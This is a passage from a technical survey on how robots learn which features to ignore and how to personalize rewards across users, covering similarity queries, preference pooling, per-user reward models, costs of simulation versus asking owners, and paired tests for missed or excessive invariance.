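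SIRL trains an encoder to place similar movements close together. It uses the same triplet loss as TCN, but the similar pairs come from people's judgments instead of from two cameras filming the same moment. If a person pairs movements A and B and leaves out C, SIRL applies the loss twice, once with A as the anchor and once with B, because A and B have the same role in the question. The robot can then use these embeddings as input when it learns a particular person's reward from comparisons.

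In the user study, ten people each answered 100 similarity questions about a simulated robot arm. Embeddings trained on their answers predicted the two features that mattered, the arm's distance from the table and from a laptop, twice as well as those from an untrained network. They also helped the robot learn the preferences of a person whose similarity answers weren't in the training data. The improvement in predicting preferences was much smaller than in experiments with simulated people.

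Some participants changed their minds about which movements were alike after seeing them from another angle. Others struggled when one pair of movements matched in distance from the table and another in distance from the laptop. Bobu and colleagues had told everyone which two features were of interest, so the study doesn't show whether similarity questions can uncover features that nobody has mentioned.

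Changing one thing at a time, as DFA's counterfactuals try to do, can make answers clearer. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), people correct a robot by moving objects while its motion stays the same. Pushing the arm away from a laptop may also change the arm's height and its distance from other objects. Moving the laptop instead changes only the laptop's position, so only the laptop can explain the correction.

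*CRED* (2026) uses counterfactual reasoning and designs the environments in which people compare movements. In its tabletop study, participants again followed a stated preference rather than reporting their own. The instructions penalized passing over electronics 20 times as heavily as passing over fruit. The rewards learned with CRED had a median correlation of 0.97 with the intended reward, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods.

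### Indifference or inattention?

A robot could try to infer what doesn't matter from demonstrations, without asking any questions. If a person carries a mug past a laptop at a different distance each time, the distance may not matter to them. But it may also vary because they were concentrating on keeping the mug upright.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, show why demonstrations can't settle this. They model the probability that a person demonstrates a movement τ as proportional to

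exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)),

where φᵢ(τ) is the value of feature i over the whole movement, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how carefully they attend to it while demonstrating. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the probability. Someone who cares about the laptop but isn't paying attention to it (θ = 2, β = 0) produces the same demonstrations as someone who is paying attention but doesn't care (θ = 0, β = 2).

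The method looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. A language model first removes features that most people would consider irrelevant. The robot then names a feature whose relevance is uncertain, such as its distance from the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account.

Twelve people tested this by guiding a real robot arm as it carried a mug. Before giving new demonstrations, they either received no guidance, watched the robot's current attempt, or were told which feature it was uncertain about. Many of those who watched the robot misidentified the feature it had learned poorly, much as Peng and colleagues' participants struggled to explain failures.

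When the robot named a feature, people's new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards. New demonstrations made it worse by 0.018 when people had no guidance, and by 0.016 when they had watched the robot. Much of the gain from naming the feature depends on how the program weighted the demonstrations. After the robot named a feature, the program treated the new demonstrations mainly as evidence about that feature. Without this weighting, the learned reward got worse by 0.017 despite the naming. When the program applied the weighting to all three groups of demonstrations, the differences between them were no longer significant. But the weighting is justified only when it is known what people were attending to, which is why naming the feature is useful.

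The researchers had told participants that all four features mattered, so participants could not say that one was irrelevant. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could ask whether an uncertain feature matters before requesting demonstrations.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a later study by the same group, replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about features the person taught well, discards what it inferred about poorly taught ones, and assumes that features a language model labels irrelevant have weights near zero. It then asks the person to choose between movements that differ in the poorly taught features.

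Another 12 people answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks under four conditions. Discarding the unreliable inferences improved the learned reward, and so did naming the feature before the questions. Doing both improved it by more than the sum of the separate gains. Naming the feature also made the questions easier and reduced the reported workload, although participants didn't significantly prefer it. The researchers always supplied the correct feature, so the study doesn't show what happens when the robot asks about the wrong one.

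Comparisons were much less physically demanding than guiding the arm, with an average rating of 3.8 compared with 31.7 from a separate group of 12 people. The difference in overall workload was not statistically significant.

However, Merker and colleagues explain that when people consider only the named feature, their answers give no information about how to balance it against the others. A person who thinks only about the laptop can teach the robot to stay away from it, but not how far to tilt a full mug of coffee to do so. In simulations where people answered this way, the learned reward improved quickly at first but then got worse when a single feature had been poorly taught. One participant was also unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

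## What if a feature is irrelevant to one person and important to another?

In Peng and colleagues' household robot example, whether a mug's material matters depends on who wants the mug. Suppose Ana wants any mug, while Ben wants only a ceramic one because he considers glass mugs to be cups. Material is a nuisance feature for Ana and a task-relevant feature for Ben. A factory that ships the same robot to both has to decide how the robot should treat material.

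### One robot for Ana and Ben

Every scene holds one glass vessel and one ceramic vessel that differ only in material, and the ceramic one is on the left half the time. The robot earns 1 for a vessel its user accepts and 0 for one its user doesn't. Its encoder φ is invariant to material, so the two arrangements look the same to everything that comes after it:

φ(ceramic left, glass right) = φ(glass left, ceramic right).

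A designer could add a reward function fitted to thousands of Ben's answers, but it would still give "take the left vessel" the same score in both arrangements, when the correct scores are 1 and 0. Ben's expected reward is therefore 0.5, as it was for the robot that couldn't tell a red mug from a blue one, while Ana's reward is always 1. No reward function computed from the encoder's output can raise Ben's expected reward.

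If 80% of users are like Ana and 20% are like Ben, the average is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

That looks like a good score, but people like Ben bear the whole loss.

A robot that could see a mug's material would not need to know whom it was serving. It could always bring the ceramic mug and earn 1 from either Ben or Ana, since Ana doesn't mind which mug she gets. Invariance to material removes this option without benefiting Ana, at least in these scenes. It could still help her elsewhere, for example by making the robot better at picking up mugs made of unfamiliar materials.

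### Pooling everyone's answers

The factory could survey its users and combine their answers, but the result depends on the question. If it asks whether material matters, 80% say no. A majority vote then makes the robot ignore material, and the average is 0.9.

Suppose it instead asks people to choose between the two vessels and fits one reward to all the choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study this kind of pooling. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who gave each answer. In their analysis, someone with no preference picks each option half the time. People therefore choose the ceramic mug in

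0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6

of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model fits this with a reward that is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher for ceramic, so a policy that maximizes the reward always brings the ceramic mug. Pooled comparisons serve both Ana and Ben here, while pooled opinions about relevance fail Ben.

Pooled comparisons can also lead the robot to bring Ben the wrong mug if most people slightly prefer glass. Suppose people like Ana now value a glass mug at 1 and a ceramic one at 0.9, because glass is easier to clean, while Ben still values them at 0 and 1. Glass wins 80% of the comparisons, so the robot always brings glass and the average value is 0.8. Always bringing ceramic would give 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92, and even the robot that can't see material would average 0.86. The pooled robot does worse because the comparisons record which mug each person prefers but not how strongly, and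 Ben cares ten times as much as Ana.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example about a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need it.

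Given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a pooled reward provably ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. It is also proven that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons. Pooling does recover that ranking when the differences between people act like random noise with the same spread for every option. The mugs don't meet this condition because people disagree far more about glass than about ceramic.

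People can also benefit from misstating their preferences in a Borda count. If the robot could also bring a plastic beaker, someone who likes ceramic best and glass second could claim to prefer the beaker to glass. That would lower glass's score and help ceramic win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues address this with a reward model that outputs a range of values for each option instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people disagree. They tested it on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels showing which criterion was used. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range cut this to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

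A robot that scored mugs this way should bring ceramic, since some people strongly object to glass but none to ceramic. But the model doesn't learn who holds which view, so the robot would still bring ceramic to a third user who accepts only glass.

### Learning a reward for each user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, make the user an input to the reward. Their method, VPL, has an encoder that reads a few of one person's comparisons and summarizes them as a short list of numbers, z. The reward model then scores a state s as r(s, z). For a comparison in which the person preferred A to B, training maximizes

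log σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z)) − β KL[q(z | answers) ‖ p(z)],

averaged over values of z drawn from q, which is the encoder's estimate of z given that person's answers. The first term favours values of z that help predict the person's choices. The second, weighted by β, keeps the estimate close to a fixed starting distribution p(z). The policy also takes z as an input, so one policy can bring Ana the nearest mug and Ben the ceramic one.

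VPL can also select which comparisons to show a user. A choice between a ceramic mug and a broken one reveals little about the user, because nearly everyone would choose the same way. When Poddar and colleagues selected the comparisons expected to reveal the most about z, the robot reached the same performance with half as many.

In one simulated task, a robot tidied a kitchen for users who sorted objects by different attributes, such as function or material. VPL followed each user's system better than methods that used a single reward for all users, though its accuracy depended on how many examples it had of that user's choices. On chatbot data with two simulated users who disagreed about every pair, VPL predicted 75% of choices correctly, while a single-reward model predicted 50%. With four users, the figures were 61% and 53%.

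Later studies had less success with VPL. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the reward model can learn to ignore z, especially when each person has given few answers. It then applies a single reward to everyone, overriding minority preferences. To detect this, they reverse all of a user's answers to create an imaginary opposite user. If the encoder gives both users the same z, it has learned nothing about either. In a working model, the average of z changes sign between the two. Kim and Kim change the network and add a training penalty that encourages this reversal. They report that the reward model then ignores z less and makes better predictions.

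Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, tested VPL on simulated driving and robot tasks. Its accuracy on new comparisons was below that of a single reward in five of six settings. Their own method, P3L, works as follows:

1. Train an encoder to turn each movement into an embedding.
2. For every comparison, subtract the rejected movement's embedding from the chosen one's.
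3. Find the few directions along which these differences vary most, and keep each direction w together with its opposite, −w.
4. Ask a new user for some comparisons, and give more weight to the directions that predict the answers better.

Suppose material is the only direction, and ceramic scores 2 units higher than glass along w. Ben always chooses ceramic, which w predicts with probability σ(2) = 0.88 and −w with probability 0.12. Weighting w and −w by these probabilities gives him a reward that favours ceramic with a strength of 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. Ana chooses each material half the time, so w and −w predict her answers equally well and cancel out. Her reward doesn't depend on material, even though the encoder still records it. This elicited invariance doesn't affect Ben's reward.

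P3L can work with or without the identities of the people who gave the training comparisons. The table shows how often a simulated robot arm did the kitchen task its user wanted, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle.

| Number of possible tasks | Single reward | VPL | P3L with identities | P3L without identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 36% | 83% | 33% |
| 3 | 18% | 13% | 80% | 24% |
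| 4 | 0% | 10% | 66% | 5% |

Removing the identities made performance much worse, although the two versions of P3L also summarize movements differently, which may explain part of the gap. Most of the decline didn't show up in accuracy on comparisons, which fell only from 78% to 72% with four tasks. All the users were simulated and each wanted exactly one thing, so real households would probably be harder.

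Chatbot researchers use a similar structure. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proposes features that all users share and a few parameters for each person. People only have to rank answers, without explaining their criteria. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) estimates a new user's weights by logistic regression, which is stable once the features are known.

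Shared features can still fail Ben if everyone who supplied the training data was like Ana. The encoder might then discard material, and no weights could recover it. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) works out in theory how diverse users must be for shared features and individual weights to be enough.

### Choosing the features for each user

A program can also change which features the robot considers for each user. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* looks for pairs of demonstrations in which the person acted differently although the language model's list of relevant features was the same. If Ben walks past a glass mug to fetch a ceramic one, but takes the nearest mug when both are ceramic, a list without material can't explain the difference. The language model then suggests hidden preferences that could explain it and assigns each a probability. If none is clearly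 the most likely, the robot asks the user. The language model uses the answer to write a new list.

With preferences that most people share, such as avoiding hot objects, this method tended to beat a fixed list, but the difference was significant in only four of nine simulated scenarios. In a study with 12 people, policies that used their stated preferences did significantly better than those that used the fixed list. Participants also found it much easier to state a preference than to edit a list of features. But the researchers treated participants' edited lists as the correct answers, and Peng and colleagues' pilot study showed that people often choose the wrong features.

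*Masked IRL* trains a single reward whose invariances depend on the user's instruction ℓ. If mⱼ is 1 for a relevant part of the state and 0 for an irrelevant one, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state with random noise added to part j, its extra loss for invariance is

Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|.

The laptop's position can therefore be irrelevant under one instruction and relevant under another. In the test task, a robot handed over a coffee mug. Simulated users could like, dislike or ignore each of five features, such as closeness to the laptop, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences after excluding the case where a user ignores all five. The method needed up to 4.7 times less data than earlier reward models that took instructions as input. It also keeps every feature in the reward's input, so one wrong mⱼ does less damage than deleting the feature would.

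These methods can learn whom a feature matters to only if it is already on their list of features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) loosens this requirement by revising the list after deployment. It chooses the features based on what the person says, and uses demonstrations to decide how much weight to give each one.

### Three rules for combining people's invariances

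A designer could ignore only the features that everyone calls irrelevant, ignore those that the majority calls irrelevant, or keep the feature and condition on the user. The table gives Ben's score under each rule. Under the first two, the robot is assumed to maximize a reward fitted to pooled comparisons, using whatever features the rule leaves visible. In the last column, people like Ana tell the factory that material matters.

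| Rule | Ben's score if others don't mind | Ben's score if others slightly prefer glass |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore only what everyone calls irrelevant | 1 | 0 |
| Follow the majority | 0.5 | 0 |
| Condition on the user | 1 | 1 |

**Ignoring only what everyone calls irrelevant** keeps material visible because Ben objects, though the reward may not use it in his favour, as the last column shows. The rule works with anonymous answers, so users give up little privacy. But a single objection, even a mistaken one, stops the program from varying a feature. The robot is then less robust to changes in that feature and needs real examples to learn to cope with them. A small panel can also miss people like Ben. If a feature matters to 1% of users, a random panel of 100 includes none of them 37% of the time.

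**Following the majority** needs the fewest answers, which can also be anonymous. It allows more augmentation, so the robot should cope better with unfamiliar kitchens. Voting removes isolated mistakes but not common ones, such as forgetting to mention an object's shape.

**Conditioning on the user** can serve everyone, but each person has to supply data. Suppose the robot starts with a 20% belief that its user is like Ben, and the user picks ceramic over glass five times in a row. Someone like Ana would do that by chance once in 32 times, so the belief rises to

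0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/32) ≈ 89%.

If "no preference" is an allowed answer, the robot could find out with one question whether a user cares about a feature. It would have to ask about other features too, and a wrong conclusion could make it ignore something the user cares about. The robot can still learn to ignore material when serving Ana, but its robustness to changes in material then depends on recognizing her.

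The designer also has to turn each person's reward into behaviour. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) lists several ways to do this with language models. A designer can train a separate policy for each user, train a small add-on for each user, or have a shared policy propose several answers and use the user's reward to pick one. The last option needs no extra training, but a robot's shared policy would have to be able to propose fetching the ceramic mug.

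Personalization also raises privacy concerns. VPL and the better version of P3L need training answers grouped by person, though a random code could replace each person's name. Even the anonymous version of P3L needs answers from the person it serves. The resulting profile can be sensitive, since a preference for light mugs with large handles might reveal a weak grip. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) adapts VPL to federated learning, in which people's devices train on their own data and share model updates instead of the data. This reduces how much raw data leaves the home, but the updates can still leak information.

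### When a shared default is better

Personalization gains nothing if one action suits everybody. When people like Ana don't mind which mug they get, the robot can earn a reward of 1 from every user by always bringing ceramic, without asking questions or keeping profiles. The robot still has to see the mug's material to follow this default, so the default is not an invariance.

Bringing ceramic by default is less attractive if the ceramic mug is always farther away. Suppose the extra wait lowers its value by 0.1 for everyone. Always bringing ceramic then averages 0.9, and always bringing glass averages 0.8. A robot that brings ceramic only to the users who need it averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. Personalization adds only 0.08 to the ceramic default, which may not justify questioning every user and storing the answers. It would add much more if some users accepted only glass, because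 no single choice would then suit everyone.

A robot still needs a default for guests and new owners, who haven't answered any questions. Designers can also test one default more thoroughly than thousands of personal variants. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that personalizing to each user can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views, and it cites calls to limit personalization. In a home, those limits should cover anything that affects other people's safety. Ana can decide that material doesn't matter for her own mug, but she shouldn't be able to make the robot ignore a hot stove when Ben's children are in the kitchen.

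## How do designers' choices and people's answers compare in cost, coverage and risk?

Suppose a company sells a robot that carries mugs around the kitchen, where five features can vary: the mug's material, its colour, the wall's colour, the lighting and the mug's destination. The designers could decide which features the robot should ignore and randomize them in a simulator. Or the robot could learn which to ignore from its owner, using a method like Peng and colleagues' counterfactuals.

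### What each route costs

Asking the owner doesn't spare the designer much work, since both routes need a list of features and a way to vary them.

*Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) noted that someone had to model each new simulated task by hand, which took substantial time and expertise. *Reconciling Reality through Simulation* (2024) timed six people, five of them new to the software, as they turned real rooms into simulated ones by scanning them with a phone. They needed 14.67 minutes of active work on average. Scanning the room took about 3 minutes, adding each object 5, separating each object from the background 4, and adding each joint, such as a door hinge, 3. Using the rates before rounding, a kitchen with three added objects, five separated objects and two hinged doors would take about 42 minutes. This estimate excludes the time the software takes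 to process the scans and the work of deciding which objects to move and how far.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives an unusually full account for a robot that opens a drawer:

- Setting up the simulator took about one working day, and four tasks shared it.
- Recording 200 real demonstrations took about two working days.
- Generating simulated data took 1.5 hours and training took 9.43 hours on two high-end graphics processors, all unattended.

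With 20 real demonstrations, the policy trained in the simulator did better than one that copied all 200. Recording those 20 would take about a fifth of a day, so each task would need roughly half a day of human work if four tasks shared the simulator. But training in a simulator may require a minimum number of demonstrations. In *Reconciling Reality through Simulation*, a robot shelved a book in 90% of simulated attempts when training started from 15 real demonstrations, and in none when it started from ten.

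Randomization also uses more computation. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), a simulated robot hand learned to turn a block after about 3 years of simulated experience, or 1.5 hours of real time. With everything randomized, it needed about 100 years of experience, or 50 hours. The extra training was worth it, because the real hand managed a median of 13 turns in a row with randomization and 0 without. Most of the added time went into learning to handle varied physics, so randomizing only the colour of a wall might add much less training time.

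Published accounts rarely report how many hours designers spend choosing what to vary. A language model can do some of this work. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) had a language model write the reward and choose which physical settings to randomize for a four-legged robot. The robot walked 34% faster and 20% farther than with a set-up designed by people. Since both the reward and the randomization changed, the result doesn't show which helped.

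Peng and colleagues counted the owner's demonstrations and answers, not the minutes they took. Guan and colleagues' trainers, who judged a driving game for up to half an hour, gave about 1.3 judgements per second, or 1.1 when they also marked the image. The software applied each judgement to 1.8 seconds of play, which may help explain the pace. Demonstrations take longer. In *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), eight hours were enough for 160 demonstrations on a real robot, or 3 minutes each. The eight hours exclude simulated data, because a program generates it while people do other work.

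Prices for robot data depend heavily on what they include. *SimWeaver* (2026) estimates that a usable run costs $0.03 in simulation and $2.71 on a real robot, assuming that a person can record 104 real runs in an eight-hour day. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026) uses a Chinese quote of about $117 per usable hour of robot data. At *SimWeaver*'s rate of 13 runs an hour, that is $9 per run, more than three times *SimWeaver*'s figure, but the quote is for a full service.

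The table below applies some of these figures to the mug robot. It assumes that each of the five features causes one failure, and that the owner then spends 3 minutes on a demonstration and 1 minute on a question. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

| | Designer decides | Owner decides |
|---|---|---|
| Building scenes that can vary | About a day, once | About a day, once |
| Listing features | Rarely reported | Rarely reported |
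| Owner's time | None | 20 minutes |
| Extra computation | Up to 33 times as much training, once | Some fine-tuning in every home |
| People's time in 1,000 homes | None | About 330 hours |

For a product with many users, relying on the designer's choice takes much less effort than asking people. Asking is worth the effort only where the answer could change what the robot should do.

Rizvi and Tomar's study of how to spend a sim-to-real budget supports a similar rule for physical settings. The budget counts only runs on the "real" pendulum, not designers' hours or people's answers. The first ten runs raised the return by 427 points, and another 40 raised it by only 7. When the initial guess was close to the truth, all 50 runs together added 29 points. About five runs were enough with cleaner sensors, but with noisier ones the estimates were still improving at close to 50.

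Asking the owner a question measures the reward, much as running the robot measures the physics. By analogy, a question should help most where the designer's guess is least reliable, and it may need repeating if the owner answers carelessly. Nobody seems to have tested this by dividing a single budget between questions and robot runs.

### What five questions can settle

Five features with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 scenes. A simulator that picks scenes at random needs about 7,700 draws, on average, to produce all of them. At *SimWeaver*'s prices, that many runs would cost about $230 in simulation and $21,000 on a real robot.

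Asking the owner five questions, one per feature, takes far less effort than showing them 1,024 scenes. But these questions can't capture a feature that matters only in combination with another. Suppose the mug can be ceramic, glass, plastic or metal, and can go to the table, the sink, the dishwasher or the microwave. An owner who forgets about the microwave may say that material doesn't matter, which is dangerous in the 64 scenes where a metal mug goes into the microwave. Asking about every pair of features would add ten questions, or 190 if there were 20 features.

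Randomization produces those 64 scenes without anyone having to think of them, but the designer still has to specify the right reward for combinations of features. If the reward is 1 for any mug that reaches its destination, the robot will learn to put metal mugs in the microwave, and more samples will only make it better at doing so.

Automated choices can also miss harmful combinations of settings. Ma and colleagues' program for the walking robot tests how far each physical setting can vary while the others stay at their defaults. A robot might cope with a slippery floor or a heavy load but fall over with both. The language model then chooses ranges within these limits, and training samples the settings together, so the problem may appear later as poor performance.

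Neither designers' choices nor people's answers cover a feature that nobody listed. The block-turning hand managed only a few turns in a row with a sphere, and its developers suspected this was partly because they hadn't randomized anything to do with rolling. Asking people has a slight advantage here. Peng and colleagues let participants answer that the cause of a failure wasn't on the list, so a designer can at least learn that the list is incomplete. But this only works after the robot has failed in a way its owner can see.

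Greater variety also doesn't bring training images closer to real ones. *PyRUA-DataFarm* compared simulated and real camera frames using a statistical distance that is near zero when two collections of images look alike. Across three tasks, the distance averaged 1.93 for the plain simulator and 2.50 with random textures and lights. Jin and colleagues' robot still succeeded more often with randomization, but a designer can't assume that a wide range of colours covers the particular kitchen where the robot will work.

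### Errors that show and errors that don't

A robot that hasn't learned to ignore wall colour will fumble in a green kitchen, and its owner will complain. A missed invariance like this usually shows up as failure in a new setting. But a robot that has learned to ignore something it needs can still pass every test that assumes that thing is irrelevant.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with a classifier of handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For 87% of the test images, the classifier's answer was correct and was mathematically guaranteed to stay the same as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee is useful only if changes that small never turn one digit into another.

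The researchers changed images within that limit to try to make them look like a different digit. People saw a new digit in 37% of the images changed by a program and in 88% of those changed by hand. The classifier, which had done very well on the usual test, agreed with people on 60% of the first set and 12% of the second, about what one would expect if it always gave the original digit.

Tramèr and colleagues also prove that defining a safe change is hard. A distance measure that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Their proof concerns classification, but a designer who wants to list all the harmless edits to a kitchen faces a similar difficulty.

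People's answers can create excessive invariances too, and their errors add up. In Peng and colleagues' study, participants recognized a relevant feature 79% of the time. As an illustration, suppose that three features matter to an owner and that errors are independent. The chance of keeping all three is

0.79³ ≈ 0.49,

so about half of owners would wrongly discard at least one. Independence is a strong assumption. If the same owners made every mistake, because they had misunderstood the question, only 21% would be affected.

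The robot could ask about each feature on two occasions and discard it only if the owner says both times that it doesn't matter. If the owner's errors are independent, the chance of discarding a relevant feature falls from 21% to 0.21² ≈ 4%, and the chance of discarding at least one of three falls to about 13%. The robot would also keep more irrelevant features and so be less robust, but that is usually the better mistake because it is easier to notice than discarding a relevant feature.

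### How often are designers wrong?

No published study seems to have measured how often designers wrongly call a feature irrelevant, which makes the 79% harder to judge. The nearest evidence concerns rewards. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 expert reinforcement learning practitioners to train an agent in a small grid world. The agent had to spend as many steps as possible without being hungry, and it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

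Even so, 53% of the experts chose reward values for which the best policy was not the one they intended. For example, if the reward for quenching thirst is at least as high as the reward for being fed, the agent learns to stay at the water and keep drinking. The experts tended to judge how good each situation was on its own, but the algorithm adds up rewards over the whole episode.

The 53% can't be compared with participants' 21%, because choosing four numbers is a different task from deciding whether a mug's material matters. Still, experts made mistakes even on a task that fits in a 4 × 4 grid. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Trial and error would catch a missed invariance more readily than an excessive one, since only a missed one is likely to make the designer's own tests fail.

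A designer's mistake also affects every owner instead of just one. Suppose designers and owners are both wrong about material 21% of the time. If 1,000 owners answer for themselves, about 210 get a robot that ignores something they care about. If one designer answers for all of them, there is a 21% chance that all 1,000 get such a robot and a 79% chance that none do, so the expected number is still 210. People are more likely to notice a fault that is in every home, and one update can fix it, but a dangerous fault would put all those homes at risk at the same time.

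### Combining the two

The two routes have different weaknesses, so a designer could use each where it works best:

1. Randomize freely where nobody disputes that a feature is irrelevant, such as the lighting or a small shift of the camera.
2. Measure physical settings that the robot can measure, such as friction, and randomize what remains uncertain.
3. Ask the owner about features whose relevance is in doubt, such as material, and show scenes in which they could matter.
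4. Test the trained robot on pairs of scenes that differ only in one feature, including features that everyone has called irrelevant.

For each pair, somebody has to say whether the robot should behave differently in the two cases. If a ceramic mug may go in the microwave and a metal one may not, a robot that ignores material does the same thing both times and gets one of them wrong. One such pair is enough to expose complete invariance to material. If a robot goes wrong in only a fifth of such pairs, a designer would need 14 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake.

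With four values per feature, there are six pairs of values for each feature and 30 for all five. Other features have to vary between pairs, because a test that always sends the mug to the table would never reveal the problem with the microwave. Three of the six material pairs include metal. If the program picks a destination at random for each pair, the chance that at least one of those three involves the microwave is 58%. Running the whole set four times raises the chance to 97% but requires 120 pairs. Adversarial level design could find revealing pairs faster if the reward is right.

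Researchers have tried most of these steps separately. Peng et al. and Guan et al. used people's answers to decide what a program should alter. Rizvi and Tomar measured physical settings before randomizing around them. None of these tests used a real robot.

The two halves of a paired test exist separately. Raileanu and colleagues tested for missed invariance by swapping the backgrounds of game images and checking that agents acted the same. Tramèr and colleagues tested for excessive invariance by changing the digit in an image and checking whether the classifier's answer changed too. They had people label the altered images, and counted a digit as changed only if more than 70% of the labellers agreed on the new one. A household robot would need its owner's judgement instead. No published experiment appears to have carried out all four steps with one robot.
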